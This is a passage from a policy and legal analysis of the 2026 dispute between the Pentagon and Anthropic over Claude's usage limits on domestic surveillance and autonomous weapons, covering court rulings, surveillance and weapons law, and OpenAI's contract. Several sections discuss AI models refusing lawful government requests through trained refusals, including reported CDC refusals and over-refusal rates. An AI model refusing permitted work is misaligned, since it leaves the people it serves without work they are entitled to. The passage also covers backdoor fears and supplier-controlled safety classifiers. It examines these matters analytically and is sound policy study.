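The Pentagon says a supplier should accept the clause or leave. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but still asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On this view, the executive may do what Congress has not forbidden, and a supplier with doubts should take them to Congress. Justice Jackson's opinion gives this some support, because he thought congressional silence can sometimes invite a president to act on his own responsibility, but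 he was writing about the president's powers, not a seller's duties.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of legislation. In its view, no law required the company to supply its models for the uses it restricts, so it could refuse, and its limits might prevent harm until lawmakers acted. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* quotes Amodei describing those limits as covering only "a narrow set of cases".

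Both answers are stronger if Congress's silence shows what it wants, but here it shows very little. The Senate draft with the AI limits stalled over Iran, so the July vote did not show support for or opposition to the limits. The defeat of Liccardo's amendment is better evidence, but only 41 members of one committee voted on it.

Congress can also be slow. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year.

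In the interim, Castro would let the company decline and the Pentagon buy elsewhere, with neither forcing the other. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution was "to cancel the contract". In practice this is close to what Anthropic asked for, but Castro treats the company's limit only as a seller's condition that fills a gap, with no public authority to decide the matter for the country.

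A supplier that accepted this role would publish its limits so that legislators could respond to them. It would also commit to reviewing them once Congress acted. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could make them expire after one or two years so that it has to revisit them. A supplier could put a similar expiry date on the limits in its contracts.

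Even if Congress clearly voted to allow fully autonomous weapons, the disagreement might not end, because the law would not oblige Anthropic to supply the model for them. Kris's most extreme suggestion, regulating an essential supplier as a utility, could take away the freedom to refuse, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to do it.

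## Do these limits give a company a veto over operations?

Until Congress sets its own limits, much of the disagreement depends on the factual question of whether a company's limits give it a veto over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking one. A veto is the power to review a particular decision and stop it. A company without a veto can still obstruct a commander if its product fails to do a lawful task, even though nobody at the company has decided anything. These two problems need different remedies, but the Pentagon's case against Anthropic treated them as one.

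### One urgent request and four obstacles

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a staff officer learns that a naval base in Virginia may be attacked within two hours. She wants Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, to combine purchased phone records with travel data and list everyone who has lingered near the base that week. Most of those people are Americans. Government lawyers consider the search lawful.

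The first limit she faces is the contract. The usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and her search arguably qualifies, but the ban has no effect on the machine. Her commander can order her to go ahead, and she can do so in seconds. Anthropic would learn of the search only if somebody told it, and could then complain of a broken contract. A conscientious officer may still stop and call a lawyer because of the ban, and that could use up much of her two hours. Changing the term takes far longer. Amodei and Michael traded drafts for three months without reaching a deal.

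Claude itself may then refuse the request within seconds, if its training has left a tendency to refuse to compile lists of individuals. Neither her commander nor Amodei can lift the refusal that night, because Anthropic can't see her prompt or alter the installed model. She can give the job to analysts, or to another company's model if the network already has one. To remove the tendency, Anthropic has to train a new model and the Pentagon has to test and install it, which presumably takes weeks at best.

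Claude Gov has no runtime safeguard that can block a prompt. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score and lets it through. On Anthropic's commercial service, a safeguard might block the same prompt, and only Anthropic could lift the block. If the Pentagon ran its own blocking filter, Pentagon administrators could change the settings.

The last obstacle, a remote cut-off, would be the most like a veto, but it doesn't exist on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic can cut off commercial customers quickly, as in 2026, when it withdrew two models within hours to comply with a government order. With Claude Gov, it could at most withhold the next model, and the officer would still have the current one.

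Only the model's trained refusal stops the officer. It is hard to call that a veto, since the company shaped the model's tendency to refuse months earlier and knows nothing about the naval base, but that distinction doesn't help her. In a weapon, the model could refuse in the middle of an engagement, leaving seconds to find a substitute.

### The memorandum of March 2

The Pentagon described the supplier as much more powerful. Its reasons for the designation come from the four-page memorandum that Michael wrote while negotiating with Amodei. Michael dated the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion on social media. Pentagon rules require such a risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael later explained that his office took over this work for AI after a reorganization, but Judge Lin pointed out that he did not say anyone had amended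 the rule.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. That would be more than a veto. Two Anthropic executives swore that the company has no technical means of doing this, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin recorded that the Pentagon's account also changed. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

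He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so on the night of the alert it has the same tendencies as when the Pentagon tested it. But successive models differ, including in what they refuse. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it didn't matter whether one worried about the current model or the next. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes his reason, that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today." The Pentagon decides when to install each version, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it, because a military that never updates its models falls behind.

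Michael's third warning was of a "black box" with "hidden biases or backdoors". The warning has some basis, because nobody can reliably infer a large language model's tendencies from its internal numbers. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's file about how Anthropic would plant such a flaw. The Pentagon had audited the Anthropic software it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any tampering. Evaluators had also compared each version's answers with a baseline and with human answers before approving it. The government offered no evidence that this testing would miss a planted flaw.

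The fourth claim, that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", was better supported. In his second declaration, Michael traced the phrase to a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. By his account, then, the company was offering to relax a ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

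Yet that offer comes closer to a veto than anything else in the dispute. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban without telling the supplier anything. If they have to call for an exception, someone at the company learns about a particular operation and decides whether to allow it. By the test drawn from Huntington, this puts an outsider between an order and the officer who carries it out. Anthropic couldn't have enforced a refusal, but having officers ask a supplier for permission is a poor arrangement for an emergency. The two sides could have written emergency exceptions into the contract in advance and let officers act first and report afterward.

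Michael also cited Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the risk began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and grew as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for the approval role, went to the press and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Only the approval role would have given the company any say over an operation under way. By the May hearing, Axios reported, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, was suggesting that the main issue was trust.

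### How a model can stop a task without a switch

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, and the customer receives a copy of the finished weights. When a request resembles those the company trained the model to decline, the customer's computers produce the refusal without any outside signal.

The facts that rule out remote interference by Anthropic therefore also make the model's refusals harder to fix. A static model can't get worse, but Anthropic can't correct it in place either. The model also has very little information about who is asking and why. An official compiling a list of the president's opponents might word the request almost exactly as the officer worded hers, so training the model to refuse the official may also make it refuse the officer.

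The best-documented refusals of government work occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the agency was using the commercial model. During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the problem was "now almost resolved". Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the fix. She also accepted evidence that Anthropic's government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the limits.

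The CDC episode shows that a customer may need the company's help to fix unwanted refusals, but it reveals little about Claude Gov. The commercial product had both training and runtime safeguards, and Lin's account doesn't establish which caused the refusals.

How often Claude Gov refuses legitimate military requests matters more than whether it has ever refused one. A model that refused one request in ten would be useless in an emergency, but one refusal in 100,000 would probably cause less trouble than ordinary computer failures. Lin cited no rate, although the Pentagon's tests of each version should have produced one.

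### Two laws and two rulings

Both courts reviewed Hegseth's decision of March 3, but they applied different laws and asked different questions.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | Judge Katsas's majority, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, passed after Congress grew concerned about attacks on Pentagon systems through suppliers | Section 4713 of title 41, part of the 2018 supply chain law |
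| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Evidence stressed | Anthropic cannot reach deployed models; the Pentagon tests them; the talks were cordial | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude; they had stopped government tasks; the use of Claude in an operation led to a dispute |
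| Main question | Was there any basis for expecting covert sabotage? | Could the Pentagon reasonably fear that Claude would not do what it needed? |
| Holding | No; the designation was unlawful, and the government had retaliated against speech | Yes; the exclusion was lawful and did not punish speech |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". She observed that many software suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued in public. She held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

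Katsas's majority read the words of the 2018 law in a neutral sense, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that backed Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. It did not require a bad motive, because it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On this reading, a trained refusal fits the definition closely, since Anthropic deliberately designs Claude to decline some uses.

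The majority also gave the Pentagon more deference because the case involved national security. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A model that refuses one request hasn't shut down, but a refusal at the wrong moment could also cause an important operation to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA reports that she used the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the majority's "sterilized definition" would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on its product that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular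 overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Henderson's reading is more convincing. Congress listed "manipulate" after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that the word means something similarly hostile. If it covered any skillful design of a product, every manufacturer would be manipulating its own products. The phrase "any person" gives the majority some support, because it is broader than "adversary", the term in the older law.

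The two courts also described what seems to be the same incident differently. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Lin found that one executive had only asked a question, that Anthropic then did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Michael himself had written that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. The incident therefore gave the Pentagon some reason to doubt Anthropic's attitude, but little reason to doubt that the contract allowed the use. An executive's misgivings also cannot change how an installed model behaves.

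Trained refusals pose a problem for both rulings. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach its deployed models, which rules out sabotage during an operation but not a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model beforehand. Under her reasoning, the Pentagon can still protect itself in two ordinary ways, by testing the model and by no longer buying it. Thayer agreed with her that the words "national security" must not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's restrictions create for the military. He has a point about the uncertainty, since even a well-tested model may refuse a request nobody thought to test, but such a refusal doesn't show that the supplier is a saboteur.

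A contract term alone doesn't change what Claude does, so trained refusals were the majority's best evidence that Anthropic's preferences could affect the product's operation. But the refusals were separate from the disputed contract terms, and Lin described no instance of Claude Gov refusing a task because of either limit. If Amodei had signed the "any lawful use" clause on February 27, the installed model would have refused the same requests the next day. A rival that accepted the clause could also deliver a model with trained refusals.

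Trust is the only connection between a supplier's position on contract terms and its model's refusals. A supplier that accepts its customer's terms may be quicker to remove an unwanted refusal and less likely to train new ones into the next model. This is a sensible reason to prefer another supplier, but a weak reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic its reasons before acting, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a firm the government had labeled a "Chinese military company". Katsas's majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to delay notice when national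 security is urgently at stake.

The full D.C. Circuit may still take up the case. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

### Replaceable models, testing and fixed versions

The Pentagon can protect itself against unwanted refusals without calling anyone a security risk. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should treat commercial models as replaceable parts of a system it controls. They define decision sovereignty as a state's authority over six things:

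- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how the system divides tasks among models and reviewers;
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes;
- what the system refuses or refers to a superior;
- what it records for later review;
- who gives final approval for an action.

Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee this authority, because a supplier's choices may determine which options that person sees.

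Wei and Shu describe how a supplier can influence operations without bad intent, for example by restricting a model, updating it or threatening to withdraw it. The supplier may also know things about the model's behavior that the customer can't find out. The least obvious influence occurs as staff gradually adapt their expectations to what the product allows. After a few refusals, the officer might stop asking for such searches, and a record of refusals would not show that change.

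The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it promotes its authors' own design, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose internal methods they keep secret. But its main recommendation, which doesn't depend on those methods, is that the state own the software that sends requests to the models, and that the models return answers in a common format. The state could then replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding the rest of the system. If no replacement were available, the system would continue in a reduced form.

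If Claude refused the officer's search, this software could send the request to a second model or to human analysts within seconds. The second model might do the work badly, or it might refuse too, since AI companies try to prevent similar kinds of misuse. The Pentagon would also have to pay for, test and approve at least two models for classified networks. In February 2026 it had only Claude for its most sensitive work, so switching would have been difficult.

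Easy replacement weakens refusals as a check on abuse. If the software automatically sends every refused request to another model, the most permissive supplier in effect sets the standard for all of them. Wei and Shu count control over refusals as part of the state's authority and say little about officials who might misuse it. The logs they propose could help, because inspectors or members of Congress could see from them which requests a model had refused and what officials did next.

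Testing makes refusals more predictable if the tests are large enough. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, at random. Evaluators who try 500 such requests have a 61 percent chance of seeing no refusals. They need to try about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The tests should also include awkward cases, such as lawful searches that involve Americans. Suppliers could help evaluators by disclosing which kinds of request they have trained a model to decline.

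Test results remain reliable only while the model stays the same. Wei and Shu therefore want states to be able to keep a fixed version and return to an earlier one if an update causes problems. The Pentagon already controlled when it installed new versions of Claude Gov. But Hegseth's own AI strategy works against keeping a version fixed. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out what each one refuses.

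Wei and Shu's design also limits the state. No model's output could directly trigger the use of force, and a designated person or institution would have to approve the action first. This resembles Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and may be stricter. If the Pentagon adopted the whole design, it would depend less on any supplier, but it would impose on itself much the same restriction it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

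## Does existing law already rule out what the companies forbid?

If the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human control, Anthropic's two limits denied the Pentagon nothing it was entitled to. If the law allows some of this, the limits changed policy, and Hegseth had more reason to object. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its talks with the Pentagon had convinced it that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Amodei thinks some of it is legal. He is closer to the truth, mainly because American law restricts how the government obtains data much more than how it analyzes data it already has.

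### What the government may do with Americans' data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a warrant. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a telephone company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that they needed one, because such a record gives an intimate picture of a person's life. The majority said its decision was narrow and did not address collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

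Carpenter's phone companies handed over his records under a court order. Data brokers sell similar records, which they gather mostly from apps and advertising networks, and government lawyers argue that buying something on the open market isn't a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. The National Security Agency told him in 2023 that it bought records of internet traffic inside the United States, but not the content of messages. A 1986 statute forbids phone and internet companies to give the government customer records voluntarily, but it doesn't cover most brokers. The House passed a bill to close that gap in April 2024, but it died in the Senate.

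Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act instead let agencies compel American communications companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explains that the agencies also received the American side of any conversation with a target, which the government calls "incidental" collection. They could then search the collected messages for particular Americans. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court in 2019 and a New York district judge in 2024 supported the argument that such a search needs a warrant or a recognized exception, while the special court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance rejected it.

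Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under orders already in force, which remain valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. They run out on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Until then, companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day (Michigan Public, 2026). After March, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Wyden was insisting on a warrant requirement.

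When Congress wanted companies to take part in surveillance, it used the statute to oblige them to assist, protect them from lawsuits and give a court the power to enforce the government's directives. Congress has passed no comparable surveillance law that obliges the maker of an AI model to analyze Americans' data.

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection that the surveillance act doesn't cover. It lets agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's procedures, in a 2016 manual, treat anything the public can buy as publicly available. An intelligence unit still needs an authorized mission that requires the information, must consider extra safeguards when the data is voluminous or sensitive, and may not collect information solely to monitor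 constitutionally protected activity. But the president can amend the order, and the Pentagon can amend the manual if the attorney general agrees.

Trump showed in June 2026 how easily a president can replace rules of this kind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", a ban that adds nothing to existing law. It also rescinds President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance. That guidance, which lasted less than two years, had barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text merely "pays lip service" to civil liberties.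 The practical loss may be small, since the Constitution and the 2016 manual contain similar rules.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is harder to change because it is a statute. The act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it, as the Insurrection Act does in some emergencies. In September 2025 a federal judge found that troops sent to Los Angeles had violated the act, though an appeals court quickly put his order on hold. The act covers soldiers who arrest or search people, but mostly not analysts who study data. Another statute lets the military share information it collects during normal operations with the police.

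### Profiling a city from purchased data

Suppose a military intelligence unit believes foreign agents are working in an American port city of 300,000 people. It buys several data sets and asks an AI model to find the agents.

| Step | Legal position |
| --- | --- |
| Buy a year of phone location records, which carry an advertising number instead of a name | Government lawyers consider this lawful; *Carpenter* left the point open |
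| Buy property, voter and shopping records | Generally lawful, though some states restrict the use of voter rolls |
| Match each phone to the address where it spends the night, and so to a name | No statute specifically forbids it; a court might call it a search |
| Write a file and a risk score for every resident | Requires an authorized mission; records of worship or protest may break the Privacy Act |
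| Search Section 702 intercepts for the 200 highest scorers | The surveillance court permits such searches if they are likely to find foreign intelligence; the New York ruling would require a warrant or an exception |
| Send soldiers to detain them | A crime under the Posse Comitatus Act unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it |

Only the detention is plainly unlawful. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement that courts have sometimes read broadly. The unit could also tell the model to leave religion and politics out of the files, though the underlying data would still show whose phone was at a mosque every Friday.

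The strongest legal objection is to the matching. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 percent of them, so an advertising number gives people little anonymity. In 2021 a federal appeals court stopped Baltimore's police from using aerial photographs that tracked people's movements across the whole city, because the combined record revealed too much about individuals. By that reasoning, assembling a file from purchased data could be a search even if each purchase is not. But Baltimore's police had commissioned the photographs themselves for ordinary law enforcement, and a court might well treat a purchase for foreign intelligence differently.

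Until recently, the cost of labor prevented much of the surveillance that the law doesn't forbid. If an analyst needs an hour to compile each file, 300,000 files take about 150 working years. If a model needs a minute per file, 1,000 copies finish in five hours. Congress wrote none of these statutes with that change in mind, so Anthropic's surveillance limit forbade something officials could plausibly claim a right to do.

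### Directive 3000.09 and the law of armed conflict

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, which a deputy defense secretary issued in 2012 and another reissued in January 2023. The original text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once activated. Because the definition says "can", a weapon counts as autonomous even if a supervisor is watching and could override it.

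The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, so a commander who confines a weapon to a stretch of open sea for two hours, after checking that only enemy warships are there, might satisfy the directive without approving each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text doesn't require this, though the statement may describe what the Pentagon does.

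The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly through its review process. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts. Before the weapon goes into service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an adversary who tries to defeat it.

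The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons. A language model that ranks targets for an officer is probably not a weapon system by the directive's definition, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

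Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

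The update Trump ordered in June was due by September 3, and the defense secretary must review the directive every year after that. Trump wanted the update to account for "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to respect the chain of command. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty update would endanger American troops and allies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the revision as a chance to tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things. The secretary can still loosen the revised directive without asking Congress, although some bills now before the Senate would write parts of it into law, as Liang reported.

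The law of armed conflict binds the Pentagon more firmly. Commanders must direct attacks only at military targets, must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. No treaty in force specifically bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon holds that these duties fall on people, not on weapons, and that a commander may therefore lawfully use a machine that selects targets if there is good reason to expect it to attack the right ones.

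How much Anthropic's weapons limit added to the law therefore depends on how well the system works. Using a system on its own in a village is already illegal if it can't tell a fighter from a farmer. But the law may well permit autonomous use of a system that distinguishes warships from ferries more reliably than a tired sailor, and a contract that forbids such use goes further than the law does.

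### How well AI selects targets and advises on force

Published figures on target recognition are scarce. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven's algorithms. The algorithms' accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. Newer systems are presumably much more accurate.

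Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. If it detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military, it will flag 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. About two thirds of the flagged vehicles would be civilian, so the commander would need other information before attacking any of them.

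Newer evidence on planning comes from trials the US Air Force ran in 2025, which compared AI software with human staff at drawing up options for attack. In one, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and the staff produced three in 16 minutes, but the general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. By early 2026 the Air Force had reported that in a later trial 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of those the staff produced in about 19 minutes. The Air Force was evaluating its own project, and it quoted the result for the best of several programs. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that people do better on a well-defined task with a limited set of options.

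Language models' judgments about whether to use force at all look worse. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation considerably more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The advice an official receives may therefore depend on which company supplies the model.

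In a February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered or gave in completely. The study covered few games, used one set of rules and had no human players for comparison, and companies have since released stronger models. The models may also have acted this way because they treated the crisis as a game. But they had no special training for war, and an official who asked one for advice in a real crisis would have little basis for expecting more restraint.

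None of these tests covers close ground combat, which Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, considers the hardest case. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He authorized his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concedes that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports. But he argues that machines cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He offers no data, and in his own example human judgment failed. He is more persuasive when he narrows his claim, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

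This suggests that a ban on fully autonomous weapons forbids roughly what the law already forbids on a crowded street, but far more than the law forbids on the open sea. Amodei's limit did not distinguish between the two settings.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

On February 28, OpenAI published excerpts from its contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The weapons clause forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not human control of each attack, so it is hard to name a weapon that the clause forbids and the Pentagon's own rules allow.

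OpenAI says the contract freezes these standards, so that a later change in law or policy would not loosen its terms. The published wording supports this only in part. The sentence that requires rigorous testing cites the directive of January 25, 2023, by date. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", which could mean the policy in force on the day of use. The difference matters because Trump has ordered the directive revised, and a court would have to look at the full contract to settle which policy applies.

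The surveillance terms, which at first barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied that ban to a list of existing laws and orders, changed within days. On March 2 OpenAI announced an added term that bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired" personal information. That would rule out the port city project, nearly all of which may be legal. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave some room for argument, and the contract does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. Still, the Pentagon accepted a limit that goes beyond the law on the point Amodei had raised, one day before the date on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

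OpenAI relies more on technology than on wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for prohibited uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. That is a fair point for a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon wanted technical safeguards too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

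This arrangement gives OpenAI far more practical power over military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system, and says it keeps "full discretion" over them. Huntington's test counts against this, because an outsider's software could block an order. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies are supposed to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. For the February terms to survive the memorandum, OpenAI and the Pentagon would have to agree on who controls the classifiers.

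Other suppliers asked for fewer restrictions. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work in February. The Information reported that Google signed a classified agreement in April allowing use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement states that the parties don't intend the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and obliges the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Since Google can't enforce the statement of intentions, it hardly restricts the Pentagon, though it may help an officer who wants to object to a particular use.

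A limit that restates the law is easy for a military to accept and can still be useful. It gives the supplier a contractual claim if officials break the law, and if it refers to the law as it stood on a certain date, it also protects against quiet changes in policy. But it can't prevent the practices that worried Amodei most, because they were legal. Only a limit that goes beyond the law can do that, and then the supplier has to explain why its judgment should rule out practices the legislature hasn't banned.

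### Citizens' rights and the conduct of war

Amodei's two limits also differ in how much they affect command authority. A general does not command the residents of an American city, and any power the Pentagon has to collect information about them comes from statutes and executive orders, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment. A supplier that declines to profile those residents withholds help from the government but usually does not interfere with military command. The exception is when the armed forces are protecting themselves at home, as with the threatened naval base in Virginia, where the search was part of a military task.

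Choosing which weapons and methods to use against an enemy is the core of military command. The president's constitutional claim is strongest there, and courts rarely interfere. Hegseth's objection therefore has more force against the weapons limit than against the surveillance limit, because a supplier that forbids a lawful weapon comes much closer to making a decision that civilian control reserves for officials. Congress can hold officials to account for such choices, and commanders who break the law of war can face a court-martial.

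People whom the government watches in secret have weaker remedies. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians sued over an Army program that had gathered information about political activity across the country. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could show no specific harm beyond being discouraged from speaking. People who never learn that the government has a file on them have even less chance of challenging it. This makes an outside check on domestic surveillance more valuable, but that doesn't mean a company should provide it.

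Anthropic's technical argument, by contrast, is mostly about weapons, where the Pentagon has the strongest claim to decide. A compromise could have let officials overrule the company's warning about weapons after hearing the evidence, while keeping a ban on profiling Americans until Congress decided the matter. The terms OpenAI announced on March 2 were fairly close to that.

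## Technical locks that governments chose: nuclear weapons, GPS and exported aircraft

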